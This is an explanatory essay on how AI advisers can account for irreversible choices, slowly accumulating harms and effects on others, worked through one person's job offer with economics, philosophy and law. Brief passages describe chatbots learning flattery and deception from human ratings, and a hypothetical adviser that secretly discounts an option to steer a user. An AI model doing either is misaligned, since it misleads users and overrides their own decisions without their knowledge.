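# How AI Advisers Can Account for Irreversible Choices and Later Effects on a Person's Life

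## What an adviser optimises and what a stated goal leaves out

An AI adviser is a system that recommends choices to a person. The term covers ranking algorithms, which pick the videos, posts or job adverts somebody sees, and chatbots, which many people now consult about work, money, health and relationships. Developers build or train these systems to increase a measurable quantity, such as clicks or approval ratings, and a chatbot usually also works towards the goal the person states. These measures miss some consequences of people's choices. Some choices cannot be undone, and others cause harm gradually or start a chain of changes that affects other people.

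Researchers disagree about whether and where an adviser should account for consequences that a person's stated goal leaves out. On the narrowest view, someone who asks about pay should get an answer about pay. Decision theorists would include later effects in the model the adviser uses to compare options. Some AI safety researchers would penalise actions that destroy options, and others would ask people to judge the advice once they know its results. A choice can also change what a person values, and then somebody has to decide whether the earlier or the later values count. A final proposal is to keep the adviser's objective unchanged and set rules for the conversation.

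### Objectives, states, horizons and proxies

The *objective* of a system is the quantity its developers built or trained it to maximise. The *state* is everything about a person's situation that affects what can happen next, including her savings, contract, health and who lives nearby. The *horizon* is how far ahead the objective counts consequences. In its simplest form, an objective with a horizon of H years is the sum r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_H), where s₁ is the state after one year and r, the reward, is a rule that gives each state a score. An objective can go wrong because H is too small or r leaves out something that matters.

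A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the everyday examples of schools measuring test scores because they care about education and people counting steps because they care about health. Proxies are useful because what matters is hard to measure, but they tend to fail when people optimise for them, a pattern called Goodhart's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) trace the name to a narrower claim, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

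Ranking systems show how an objective is built in practice. Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe a common design in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022). Moderation first removes banned items. A fast, crude search then cuts a pool of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. The system scores each candidate and shows the best, often after adjusting the selection for variety. The score is typically a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that this user will click, share, reply and so on, plus other signals such as the credibility of the source. Stray and colleagues define *engagement* as behaviour in normal use that people think correlates with value to somebody. That correlation can be weak. For example, if older users read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they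 are.

The social network X, for example, describes the final score in its ranking code as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. It released the code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and its description for the May 2026 release is the same on this point. Outsiders still see only part of the system, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions how much clarity a partial release can bring.

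The weights in such a sum strongly affect which posts rank highest. After the company published an earlier version in 2023, *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relayed one reading of the documentation, on which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. On those weights, a post with a 2% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores more than four times as high as a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* points to a high weight on predicted negative feedback as well, and warns that platforms change their weights often. But a user's regret about an evening spent on the site counts in the sum only if she presses a button to report it.

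Developers give a chatbot its objective by asking people to rank several answers to the same prompt, then training it towards the kind of answer that ranks higher. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as giving the system a partial encoding of human values. People usually rank answers soon after reading them, so someone comparing two replies about a job offer can't see how the job turned out. Neth treats flattery and deception by chatbots as proxy failures of this kind, since users like the answers that result. Whether a trained chatbot maximises anything when it answers is disputed, so "objective" here means only the quantity that training increased.

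### Ana's question

Ana has a permanent job in the city where she lives with her partner. A firm abroad offers her a job, and she asks an adviser whether taking it will raise her pay next year. The new job will raise it by 10 units. Pay next year is her *stated outcome*, the result she asked about. An adviser that optimises only the stated outcome recommends the move, which is a correct answer to her question.

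Ana did not mention that her old employer will never take her back. *Irreversibility* is the degree to which she cannot undo a choice, and its measure is the cost of getting back: the least that Ana would have to give up, in money, time or anything else, to return to her earlier state or to one that she finds just as good. Changing a phone contract costs a small fee to reverse. No sum will buy back Ana's post, and unless she can find another as good, her choice sits at the far end of the scale. (If she is about to learn something that bears on the decision, keeping the post has an extra worth, which economists call quasi-option value.)

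The new job also has long hours, which wear down her sleep and her friendships. These are *stock variables*, parts of the state that build up or wear away over time. Next month's level is this month's level, minus the wear, plus the recovery. One late evening changes almost nothing, so an adviser that looks only at one evening or one week finds almost no harm, even though the losses add up. Debt and physical fitness work the same way.

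Ana's partner must also move and find new work. This is a *second-order effect*, a consequence that follows from the direct result of a choice. The test is whether the effect would disappear without that direct result. If Ana could do the new job from her present flat, she would still get the raise and lose the old post, but her partner would not have to move. The partner's upheaval therefore follows from the relocation. Ana herself may also experience second-order effects, for instance if her partner resents the move.

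The three omissions come together in Ana's case, but each can occur alone:

- Suppose the new firm is across the street and the hours are the same as before. Ana still cannot get her old post back, yet nothing wears down and her partner's life does not change. Only the irreversibility is left.
- Suppose she stays with her employer and takes on overtime that she can drop in any week, while her partner is away and notices nothing. Her sleep runs down, and it recovers when she stops. That is a stock variable by itself, as long as she stops in time. A stock that recovers slowly, or never, brings irreversibility in with it.
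- Suppose the firm abroad wants her for six months at normal hours, with a guaranteed return to her post, and her partner takes leave to come along. The partner's disruption is a second-order effect of a choice that Ana can reverse cheaply and that drains nothing.

An adviser could therefore catch one of these effects and miss the others. A warning about burning bridges does nothing for Ana's sleep.

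### Why an optimiser uses up what it does not count

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives reasons to expect the effects an adviser ignores to turn out worse than luck alone would make them. If the adviser merely overlooked these effects, they could as easily be good as bad.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's true utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A machine receives a proxy for U that counts only some of the attributes, and it moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

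Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every uncounted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is by contradiction. If the process settled with some uncounted attribute still above its floor, the machine could lower that attribute a little without changing the proxy. This would free some resources, which the machine could use to increase a counted attribute and raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

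Neth works a small case with two attributes, happiness and beauty. Pay and friendships will serve as well. Call them x and y, let the true total be x + y, set both floors at zero, and let the resource limit be 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. (These units have nothing to do with Ana's raise of 10.) The best feasible state is x = y ≈ 3.32, with a total of 6.64. Now start at x = y = 3 and maximise pay alone. The model does not fix the route, but one possible route runs like this:

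| Stage | Pay (x) | Friendships (y) | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources go into pay | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| One unit of friendship given up | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| All of it given up | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first, increasing the proxy also raises the total. After that, each unit of friendship given up adds less pay, first 0.42, then 0.17, then 0.08. A person would stop trading early on, but the machine continues because its objective includes pay and not friendship, so even a gain of 0.08 counts as an improvement. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the same point about general-purpose AI, where optimisation can give up very large amounts of an omitted feature for very small gains in the proxy.

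Maximising Ana's pay can harm the things she left out of her goal because they compete with pay. If friendships and pay did not compete for the same hours, maximising pay would leave her friendships alone. Long hours earn money, and so may giving up a secure post or moving to a place where her partner has no work. Employers often pay extra for bad hours, poor security and awkward locations, so an adviser that searches a hundred offers for the highest salary will tend to find jobs with these terms, even though nobody told it to look for them.

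Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that the loss has no limit if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, for every u.) Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this. The second is that at least one uncounted attribute can fall low enough. In the case above, if friendships could fall to −10, pay could creep up to 4.32 while the total fell to about −5.7.

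Neth accepts the first theorem but finds fault with what the second one shows. When an attribute has a floor, maximising the proxy can leave the person better off. Somebody who starts at x = y = 2, for example, has a total of 4, and maximising pay raises it slightly, to 4.25. The compactness condition also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can plainly do harm in those cases too. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance: some uncounted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state that has it at the floor is worse than today. Where that holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave the person worse off than she started. It holds at the starting point (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). This seems the more useful condition for advice, because Ana could check whether she left anything out of her question whose complete loss no salary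 within her reach would make up for. If her friendships are like that, an adviser that keeps maximising her pay will end up harming her.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply their model to a recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The designers put revenue and engagement into the proxy because those are easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest possible true utility is 20, with each attribute at five. Maximising the sum of revenue and engagement instead drives the other two attributes to zero and gives a true utility of about 14. In the paper's own runs, every choice of two attributes for the proxy ended in a loss.

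They take clickbait, addiction and polarisation online as signs that this is already happening. Stray and colleagues are more careful, reporting evidence on both sides about social media and well-being and noting that most studies could not separate the effect of the ranking from everything else on the platform. The model shows how such harm could arise, and real platforms may well behave this way, but the observational studies do not settle whether they do.

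Another reason for caution in applying the model to Ana is that both theorems describe the end of a long process, not how fast it runs. A single answer has little influence on Ana, and she can ignore it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, while a sufficiently limited agent with a suitable proxy can improve on the present. Concern about an adviser should therefore grow with the number of options it searches, how often a person follows its advice, and how much it can do on their behalf without asking.

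Even with the missing attributes added to its objective, an adviser can leave a person worse off if it weighs them wrongly. Cross and colleagues study proxies that count everything a person cares about but trade the items off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI restaurant manager counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, but some proxies of this form still sacrifice satisfaction completely. In Ana's two-attribute case, a proxy that values friendships at half their worth settles at a total of about 6.5, which is better than where she started, but one that values them at a tenth of their worth settles at about 5.0, which is worse. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies of this kind exist under certain conditions, but they do not estimate how often training would produce one.

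### Why a longer horizon is not enough

Sometimes the reward measures the right thing but the adviser looks too few years ahead, and a longer horizon corrects the advice. Suppose the job abroad pays Ana 10 units a year more than her old post for two years, after which the contract ends and she earns 8 units a year less than in her old post for three years. With a horizon of one year, the move scores +10. With a horizon of five years, it scores 20 − 24 = −4, and the advice changes.

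Ana's actual case is different. Suppose the raise is worth 10 units every year, while the harm to her sleep and friendships is 3 units in the first year and grows by 3 each year. Over ten years, the extra pay comes to 100 and the harm to 165. An objective that counts only pay scores the move at +10 over one year and +100 over ten, so extending the horizon makes bad advice look ten times better. An objective that counts the harm but stops after one year gives +7, which still favours the move. Only an objective that counts both pay and harm over ten years gives a negative score, −65.

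An attribute that a goal omits can still matter indirectly if it affects one that the goal includes. If exhaustion would eventually keep Ana from being promoted, a far-sighted adviser that counts only pay will protect her sleep, but only up to the point where more sleep stops raising her pay. It may not protect her friendships at all. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the machine optimises its proxy over an unlimited horizon, and the uncounted attributes still fall to their minimum.

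Real recommenders have both defects. Stray and colleagues observe that current designs struggle with long-term outcomes, even where the business depends on them, as with subscription services that need to keep their customers. They also describe effects on people who never use the system, such as the residents of an obscure place that recommendations suddenly fill with visitors. An objective that adds up users' reactions leaves those residents out, however long its horizon. Stray and colleagues list long-term well-being as a major open problem. They divide it into defining well-being for the setting, measuring it in a running product, and optimising for results that arrive months or years later, of which only the last concerns the horizon.

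## The case for serving only the goal the person states

Ana asked whether the job abroad would raise her pay. On the narrowest view of advice, an adviser that answers yes and stops there has done what it should, even though it has left out her old job, her sleep and her partner. Ana is weighing those herself, and she came to the adviser for the one fact she lacked.

Ana also knows more about her circumstances than the adviser does. Her firm may be about to close her department. Her partner may have wanted to leave the city for years, and Ana may sleep badly because she hates her job. An adviser that rates the move lower because she would lose her post has to guess at these facts from what is true of people in general. The philosopher John Stuart Mill made this argument about society in 1859. He said that society has to rely on general presumptions when it interferes in someone's private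 affairs, and that even correct presumptions are as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases. An adviser with years of Ana's messages would guess better, so the argument weakens as advisers learn more about their users. But Ana can still learn things the adviser can't, for instance by talking to her partner.

Ana also has to live with the result, and the adviser doesn't. If she turns down the job at the adviser's urging and regrets it, she has lost the raise.

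The problem is worse when many people use the same adviser. Suppose a designer decides that giving up a secure post is as bad for a person as losing 12 units of yearly pay, and builds that figure into the adviser. Ana's raise is 10, so the adviser tells her to stay. It gives the same advice to everyone else whose raise is below 12, including people who are bored or about to lose their jobs anyway. An overcautious relative misleads only a few people, and other families have relatives who are too reckless. But a figure in a popular adviser pushes millions of people in the same direction, and few of them will ever see it. Some evidence suggests that people are already too cautious about major changes, and if so, pushing them to be more cautious makes their decisions worse.

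Leaving the post out of the calculation might seem to impose a value too, by treating the post as worth zero. The defender can answer that the zero applies only to the adviser's calculation, and Ana adds her own value for the post afterwards. That works as long as she takes the answer as information about pay. If the adviser says "take the job", she may reasonably think that it has already taken the post's value into account.

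### What a choice reveals

Economists can defend this division of labour with the *revealed preference* assumption, which holds that a person who picks one option when she could have had another prefers the one she picked. An observer then needs no theory of what is good for her. If Ana knows that her employer will never take her back and she leaves anyway, the move is worth more to her than her job. Her choice already reflects the permanent loss of the job, so an adviser that subtracts something further for that loss counts it twice.

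Online platforms rely on the same assumption when they treat clicks and viewing time as evidence of what users want, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They show that the assumption is reasonable if a user decides after every item whether she really wants another, because longer sessions then mean happier users.

The assumption gives less support to an adviser that knows only what the person asked. Someone who had weighed everything else could ask Ana's question about pay, but so could someone who had never thought about whether she could come back, just as easily.

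### The right to weigh one's own risks

The argument against paternalism applies even if Ana chooses badly. Mill held that a competent adult may do as she likes where her choices affect only herself, and that others may advise her but not compel her. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later turned this into a right of personal sovereignty. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes him as writing that a person "must be the one to decide—for better or worse" what happens to her life.

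Feinberg's right protects only choices that are voluntary enough. A choice is less voluntary if the person makes it under pressure, carelessly, in a state that hinders clear thinking, or on a mistaken belief about a relevant fact. The larger and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. Ana can switch phone contracts on a whim, but if she gives up a permanent post because she wrongly believes she can get it back, Feinberg's principle does not protect the choice in the same way. Irreversibility therefore matters even to a strict opponent of paternalism, because it raises the standard for how well Ana must understand the move, though it does not lower the move's value.

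On this view, predicted regret does not count against a choice. Arneson gives the example of young people who start smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. Feinberg gives the present self authority to make such a choice if it is voluntary enough, even if the older self would object.

Arneson rejects this as too absolute. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every serious decision in a person's life both interfere for her own good, but the seat belt law restricts her freedom very little and may save her life. He argues that forbidding both is fanaticism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* also starts from Mill's principle and concludes that interference for a person's own good is justified in a significant range of cases.

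Much of this dispute is about coercion. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and he accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. An adviser cannot fine Ana or lock her up, so it is less obvious that its recommendations can be paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent and solely for her own good. Lying to her or withholding information she has a right to counts as interference, but giving her information or good arguments normally does not.

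An adviser that secretly marks the job down by 12 units and tells Ana to stay comes close to meeting all three conditions. She thinks she is getting an answer about pay, she never agreed to the deduction, and the designer added it for her benefit. An adviser that confirms the raise and adds that she may not be able to come back does not interfere. The argument against paternalism is therefore much stronger against a hidden deduction than against a warning that Ana can see and ignore.

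### When more use means less welfare

Revealed preference has its own weakness, because people sometimes choose things they do not want. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that she loves crisps will refill the bowl, but she may want him to take it away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, which together produce the user's behaviour. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the site, and it correctly predicts how long the impulsive self will keep the user there.

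Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do with the time it takes to view one item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The paper calls this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she gets nothing from the content and loses W on every further item, and the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. If she visits at all, the expected totals are:

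items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, she wants two items and gains 2 from each. Suppose the platform then makes its content increasingly moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Viewing triples while her welfare falls to zero. Just beyond p = 0.8, visiting would leave her worse off, so she stops. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. A platform that tracks only the middle column would see steady improvement until she leaves.

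It also cannot distinguish this case from a good one. If the content has no impulsive pull but holds her real interest for longer, with p = 0 and q = 0.8, she again views five items, but her welfare is 10 instead of 1. Even without an impulsive self, more use can lower welfare. Suppose p and q stay the same but each item is now worth only 1.5, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. She still views five items, but her welfare is 2.5, less than the 4 she would have had from two good ones.

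The platform in this model has no profit motive and tries to make users happy, but it fails because it misreads their behaviour. A charity with the same data would make the same mistake. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. To find out whether that holds, a platform can survey people on how long they wanted to stay. In the third row of the table, the user would report wanting two items and viewing five. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, though, and cutting regretted time to zero is a poor aim in itself, since people who never visit also have no regretted time.

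The model is theoretical and does not estimate p for any real platform. If it is roughly right, it is a serious objection to advisers that infer goals from behaviour, but a weaker one to advisers that serve the goal a person states. Somebody who tells a video site that she wants to watch two items and then go to bed is speaking for her reflective self, and a system that followed her instruction would give her a welfare of 4. A defender of stated goals can therefore stop treating clicks as evidence of what people want and keep the rest of the position. But people also state goals on impulse. After a terrible day, Ana might ask at eleven at night how to resign, and her question would then be no better a guide to what she wants than a click.

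### Who decides which wants are real

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) take the criticism of preferences further in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A ranking of options mixes a person's values with impulse, addiction, passing fads and pressure from other people. When someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to what others expect. An adviser that knows only that Ana ranks pay first can't tell which of these explains her ranking.

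Economists and philosophers have tried to repair preferences by excluding choices made under addiction, or by "laundering" the preferences to correct for bias. Edelman and colleagues object that someone must then decide what counts as bias or full information, and that a theory of preference cannot settle this. The two-selves model depends on such a decision, because its makers chose to treat the reflective self's welfare as the user's.

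Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record what a person cares about and why, for example that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. The models would restrict what counts as a value, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence, without prescribing which values anybody should hold. In one example, a health assistant establishes that a person wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

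A defender of stated goals will doubt that this approach is as neutral as it sounds. If a system attributes Ana's wish for money to social pressure, it is making a judgement about her life, however it words this. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The concern about neutrality matters less if the assistant asks Ana what she means than if it guesses. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system that infers users' unstated motivations, warns that AI outputs often sound authoritative and so mask the subjective judgements behind them. It suggests letting users edit what the system proposes.

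### Telling Ana is not overriding her

An adviser can mention a drawback and still leave the decision to Ana. Feinberg's own position allows this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he holds that others may step in with information when a person is not acting fully voluntarily, but must respect the voluntary choice she then makes. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a similar principle that a chatbot should make clear any risks the person may not have considered and then respect her decision. This is a middle course between the two failures that *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes in emotionally sensitive conversations: overriding a request, which undermines autonomy, and complying uncritically, which abandons a duty of care.

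British law already requires doctors to volunteer some information. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk. She testified that this was because the risk of grave injury to the baby was very small and most women who heard about the problem would ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interests. During the birth the baby's shoulder got stuck, his oxygen supply was wholly or partly cut off for 12 minutes, and he was born with cerebral palsy. A planned caesarean would have prevented the injury.

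Montgomery had told the obstetrician more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she had not asked about specific risks. The trial judge held that general worries did not create a duty to explain the risks. The Supreme Court rejected that view, which is close to the rule that an adviser should answer only the question it is asked. It held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

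The court added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material. That also depends on how the risk would affect the patient's life, how important the benefits are to her, and what alternatives she has. Doctors must explain these things in terms she can follow, without bombarding her with technical detail. They may withhold information if she makes clear that she would rather not know, or if it would seriously harm her health, but not because she might choose what they think is the wrong option.

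By this standard, an adviser should tell Ana that she may not get her old post back, because most people in her position would care about that. The comparison is limited, though, because the judgment concerns doctors, who examine their patients and know the main risks of a treatment, while an adviser may have only one line of text from a stranger.

The defender can also cite the obstetrician's own evidence. If nearly every diabetic patient who hears about the shoulder problem asks for a caesarean, whoever decides whether to mention it largely decides the outcome. Ana's adviser could mention the lost post, the long hours, her partner's career, the exchange rate or the chance that she will love the new city. It cannot give them all equal prominence, and a designer who has it stress the first three will lead more people to stay where they are than one who has it stress the last.

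An adviser can also steer people by staying silent. Lady Hale, one of the judges, thought the obstetrician kept silent less for medical reasons than out of a belief that vaginal birth was morally preferable. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, argue that any arrangement of options makes people more likely to choose some of them. An adviser that mentions only pay makes the person more likely to move.

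Some steering is unavoidable, so it matters who sets the standard for what the adviser mentions. The court's test bases that standard on what the person would find significant rather than on what the adviser thinks is best. Someone still has to estimate what the person would find significant, and an AI company may apply one estimate to millions of users, so the worry about imposing outside values remains. That worry is weakest when the loss would be large, the choice is hard to undo and the warning takes one sentence. These are also the cases in which Feinberg requires the highest degree of voluntariness, and a person who doesn't know that she can't go back is choosing under a factual mistake.

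### What a defender can accept

Someone who thinks an adviser should serve only stated goals can still accept safeguards that the person being advised authorises. Ana might ask the adviser what she is overlooking, or leave a standing instruction to mention anything she could not reverse. The standing instruction is more useful, since Montgomery's case shows that someone can be worried and still not know which question to ask. Ana can also withdraw it if the warnings annoy her.

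A person can also change her stated goal. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice does not by itself give a user control, and examines whether she can revise a direction she set earlier. If Ana asks about pay on Monday and says on Thursday that her partner's work matters more, an adviser that keeps ranking offers by salary is no longer serving her stated goal, even if she can reject every offer.

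Finally, Ana can state long-term aims. Suppose she told the adviser in January that she never wants to lose touch with her friends. A warning about the long hours would then serve her own aim, not one supplied by a designer. That aim may conflict with her question today. Feinberg thinks people can bind their future selves, so he would give her January request some authority if she had asked the adviser to hold her to that aim. If she only mentioned the aim, she can decide today whether it still comes first. The adviser can remind her of what she said and, if she replies that pay comes first now, answer the question about pay.

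## Counting the value of keeping a choice open

Suppose Ana tells the adviser everything she knows about the move and asks for an overall recommendation. The adviser no longer has to guess her aims, but it still has to account for her being unable to come back. The designer's fixed charge of 12 units for a secure post is one way to do this, but many economists would say it is unnecessary. The adviser can use ordinary *expected utility*, which multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Its model only has to include the choices Ana will face later and what she will know then.

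### Ana's move as two decisions

The values here cover Ana's pay, sleep and friendships and her partner's work, and they are relative to staying for good, which counts as 0. The first year abroad is worth 10. After that, there is a 50% chance that the move suits her and the remaining years are worth 60 in total, and a 50% chance that it doesn't and they are worth −40. She will know which by the end of the first year, whether she goes or waits. If she goes, she cannot return, but if she waits, the offer stays open and she misses only the 10 from the first year.

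| Plan | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Move now, for good | 10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 | 20 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then move | ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 | 10 |
| Wait a year, learn, and move only if it suits her | ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 | 30 |

An adviser that settles the whole plan today, using today's averages, values going at 20 and waiting at 10, so it tells Ana to go. If it includes the decision she will make at the end of the year, the value of waiting rises to 30, and it tells her to wait. The *quasi-option value* of keeping her old post for the year is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and without it, 30 − 10 = 20.

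Ana gains from learning whether the job suits her because she can go in one case and stay in the other. Learning does not make the job any better on average. The chance that it suits her is 50% today, and in a year it will be either 100% or 0%, which still averages 50%.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument for keeping a choice open began with wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that a society could develop now or later but could never restore. They assumed that people would learn more about the consequences over time, whether or not anyone built, and showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing. Henry (1974) independently reached the same result in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

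The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says in its account of cost-benefit analysis that the value of keeping a choice open depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. If any of these is missing, Ana has no reason to wait. If she already knew that the move would suit her, she would go at once and gain 70. If she could come back free of charge, she would go at once and return if it went badly, which is worth 40. If waiting a year would teach her nothing, going now would be worth 20 and waiting only 10.

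The general formula appears in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Write S for the later worth of staying and M for the later worth of moving, both uncertain today, and E for the average over what might happen. Then:

quasi-option value = E[max(S, M)] − max(E[S], E[M])

The first term is the average result if Ana picks the better option after she learns the fact. The second is the average result if she picks the option that looks better on today's averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns a fact can always ignore it. In Ana's case it is 30 − 10 = 20.

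Fisher and Hanemann (1985) argue in *Quasi-Option Value* that the usual mistake comes from replacing uncertain quantities with their averages, as cost-benefit analysis often does. When a choice has two possible outcomes and looks favourable on average, their formula for the value of keeping the choice open reduces to the chance of the bad outcome times the loss avoided, which here is ½ × 40 = 20.

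Moving now may still be Ana's better choice when the quasi-option value is positive. Arrow and Fisher said explicitly that people should sometimes take irreversible actions. Irreversibility lowers an action's benefits, which one then weighs against its costs as usual. If Ana's first year abroad were worth 25 instead of 10, the quasi-option value would still be 20, but moving now would be worth 35 and waiting only 30. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note partly because another economist had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting.

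They also agree with him that quasi-option value is a result of a well-built decision analysis, not an input to it. This is the economists' objection to the designer's 12 units. An adviser that can only do one-shot calculations may subtract 20 from the value of Ana's move, which leaves 0 against 10 and gives the right answer. An adviser with the full model compares 20 with 30 and should subtract nothing, because any subtraction would count the lost post twice. The right correction also changes with the stakes. If the bad outcome were −10, Ana would still lose the old post by moving, but the correction would be only 5 and she should go. A penalty that ignores the value of the lost option would miss this difference.

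*Information and the Concept of Option Value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Without the prospect of learning, Ana would have moved at once for 20 rather than waited a year and moved for 10. Learning therefore improves her best plan from 20 to 30, so she should pay at most 10 for the information. An adviser that quoted the quasi-option value of 20 as a fair price would lead her to overpay.

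Fisher later argued that quasi-option value is the same quantity as the option value in the theory of business investment, the gain from being able to postpone. In Ana's case, however, that gain is 10 and the quasi-option value is 20. Fisher's algebra cancels terms that offset each other only if waiting already looked best on today's averages. Both methods lead to the same advice, that Ana should wait.

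### What would change the advice

Most choices are partly reversible. Suppose Ana can come back after a year at a cost of c, which covers the removal van, a new flat and a somewhat worse job. If the move goes badly, she loses c instead of 40, provided c is below 40. Moving now is worth 10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × c, or 40 − c/2. Waiting is worth 30, so moving now is better whenever c is below 20. If returning costs 10, she should move now, even though the move could still fail.

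The offer may also disappear while she waits. If it lapses with chance q, waiting is worth 30 × (1 − q), and it beats a permanent move, at 20, only when q is below one third. With both changes together, Ana should wait only if c is above 20 + 60q:

| Chance that the offer lapses | Worth of waiting | Wait only if a return would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 20 |
| 10% | 27 | 26 |
| 20% | 24 | 32 |
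| 30% | 21 | 38 |
| 40% | 18 | Never wait |

While the offer is secure, the value of a successful move doesn't affect whether Ana should wait. If that value were 600 instead of 60, enough to transform her life, moving now would be worth 10 + 300 − 20 = 290 and waiting would be worth 300. She should still wait, by the same margin of 10, because she can have the good outcome either way. Only the first year's gain and the risk of the bad outcome matter. Economists call this the "bad news principle", a term used in Burda's *Migration and the Option Value of Waiting* (1995). Ana should go at once if she is more than 75% sure that the move will suit her, since the expected loss from going is then less than the first year's gain of 10. If the offer might lapse, the value of a successful move does matter. With 600 at stake, a lapse chance of just over 3% is enough to justify going now.

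Burda studied people in eastern Germany deciding whether to move west, a choice very close to Ana's. In his first example, moving costs 60,000 marks and raises pay by 30,001 in the first period, then by either 60,000 or nothing in the second, with equal chances. Moving at once gains one mark on average, and waiting gains nothing. He then changes the second-period results to 70,000 and −10,000. The loss could mean that wages at home have overtaken those in the west, or that the migrant is homesick. The average is unchanged, so moving at once still gains one mark. But waiting now gains 5,000 on average, because the migrant can stay home in the bad case. The first-period raise would have to reach 35,000 for moving at once to match waiting.

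He offers this as one reason so few easterners left while western wages were much higher. He acknowledges that people may also have known too little about jobs in the west. He also warns that the possibility of return migration weakens some of his results, which fits the calculation with c.

### When only going will teach her

The example so far assumes that Ana learns the same thing wherever she spends the year. That is plausible if she doubts whether her partner can find work abroad or whether her present firm will survive, but less so if she doubts whether she would like living there. If she can find out only by moving, waiting is worth 10 and a permanent move is worth 20, so she should go. If she can also come back for less than 40, the case for going is even stronger.

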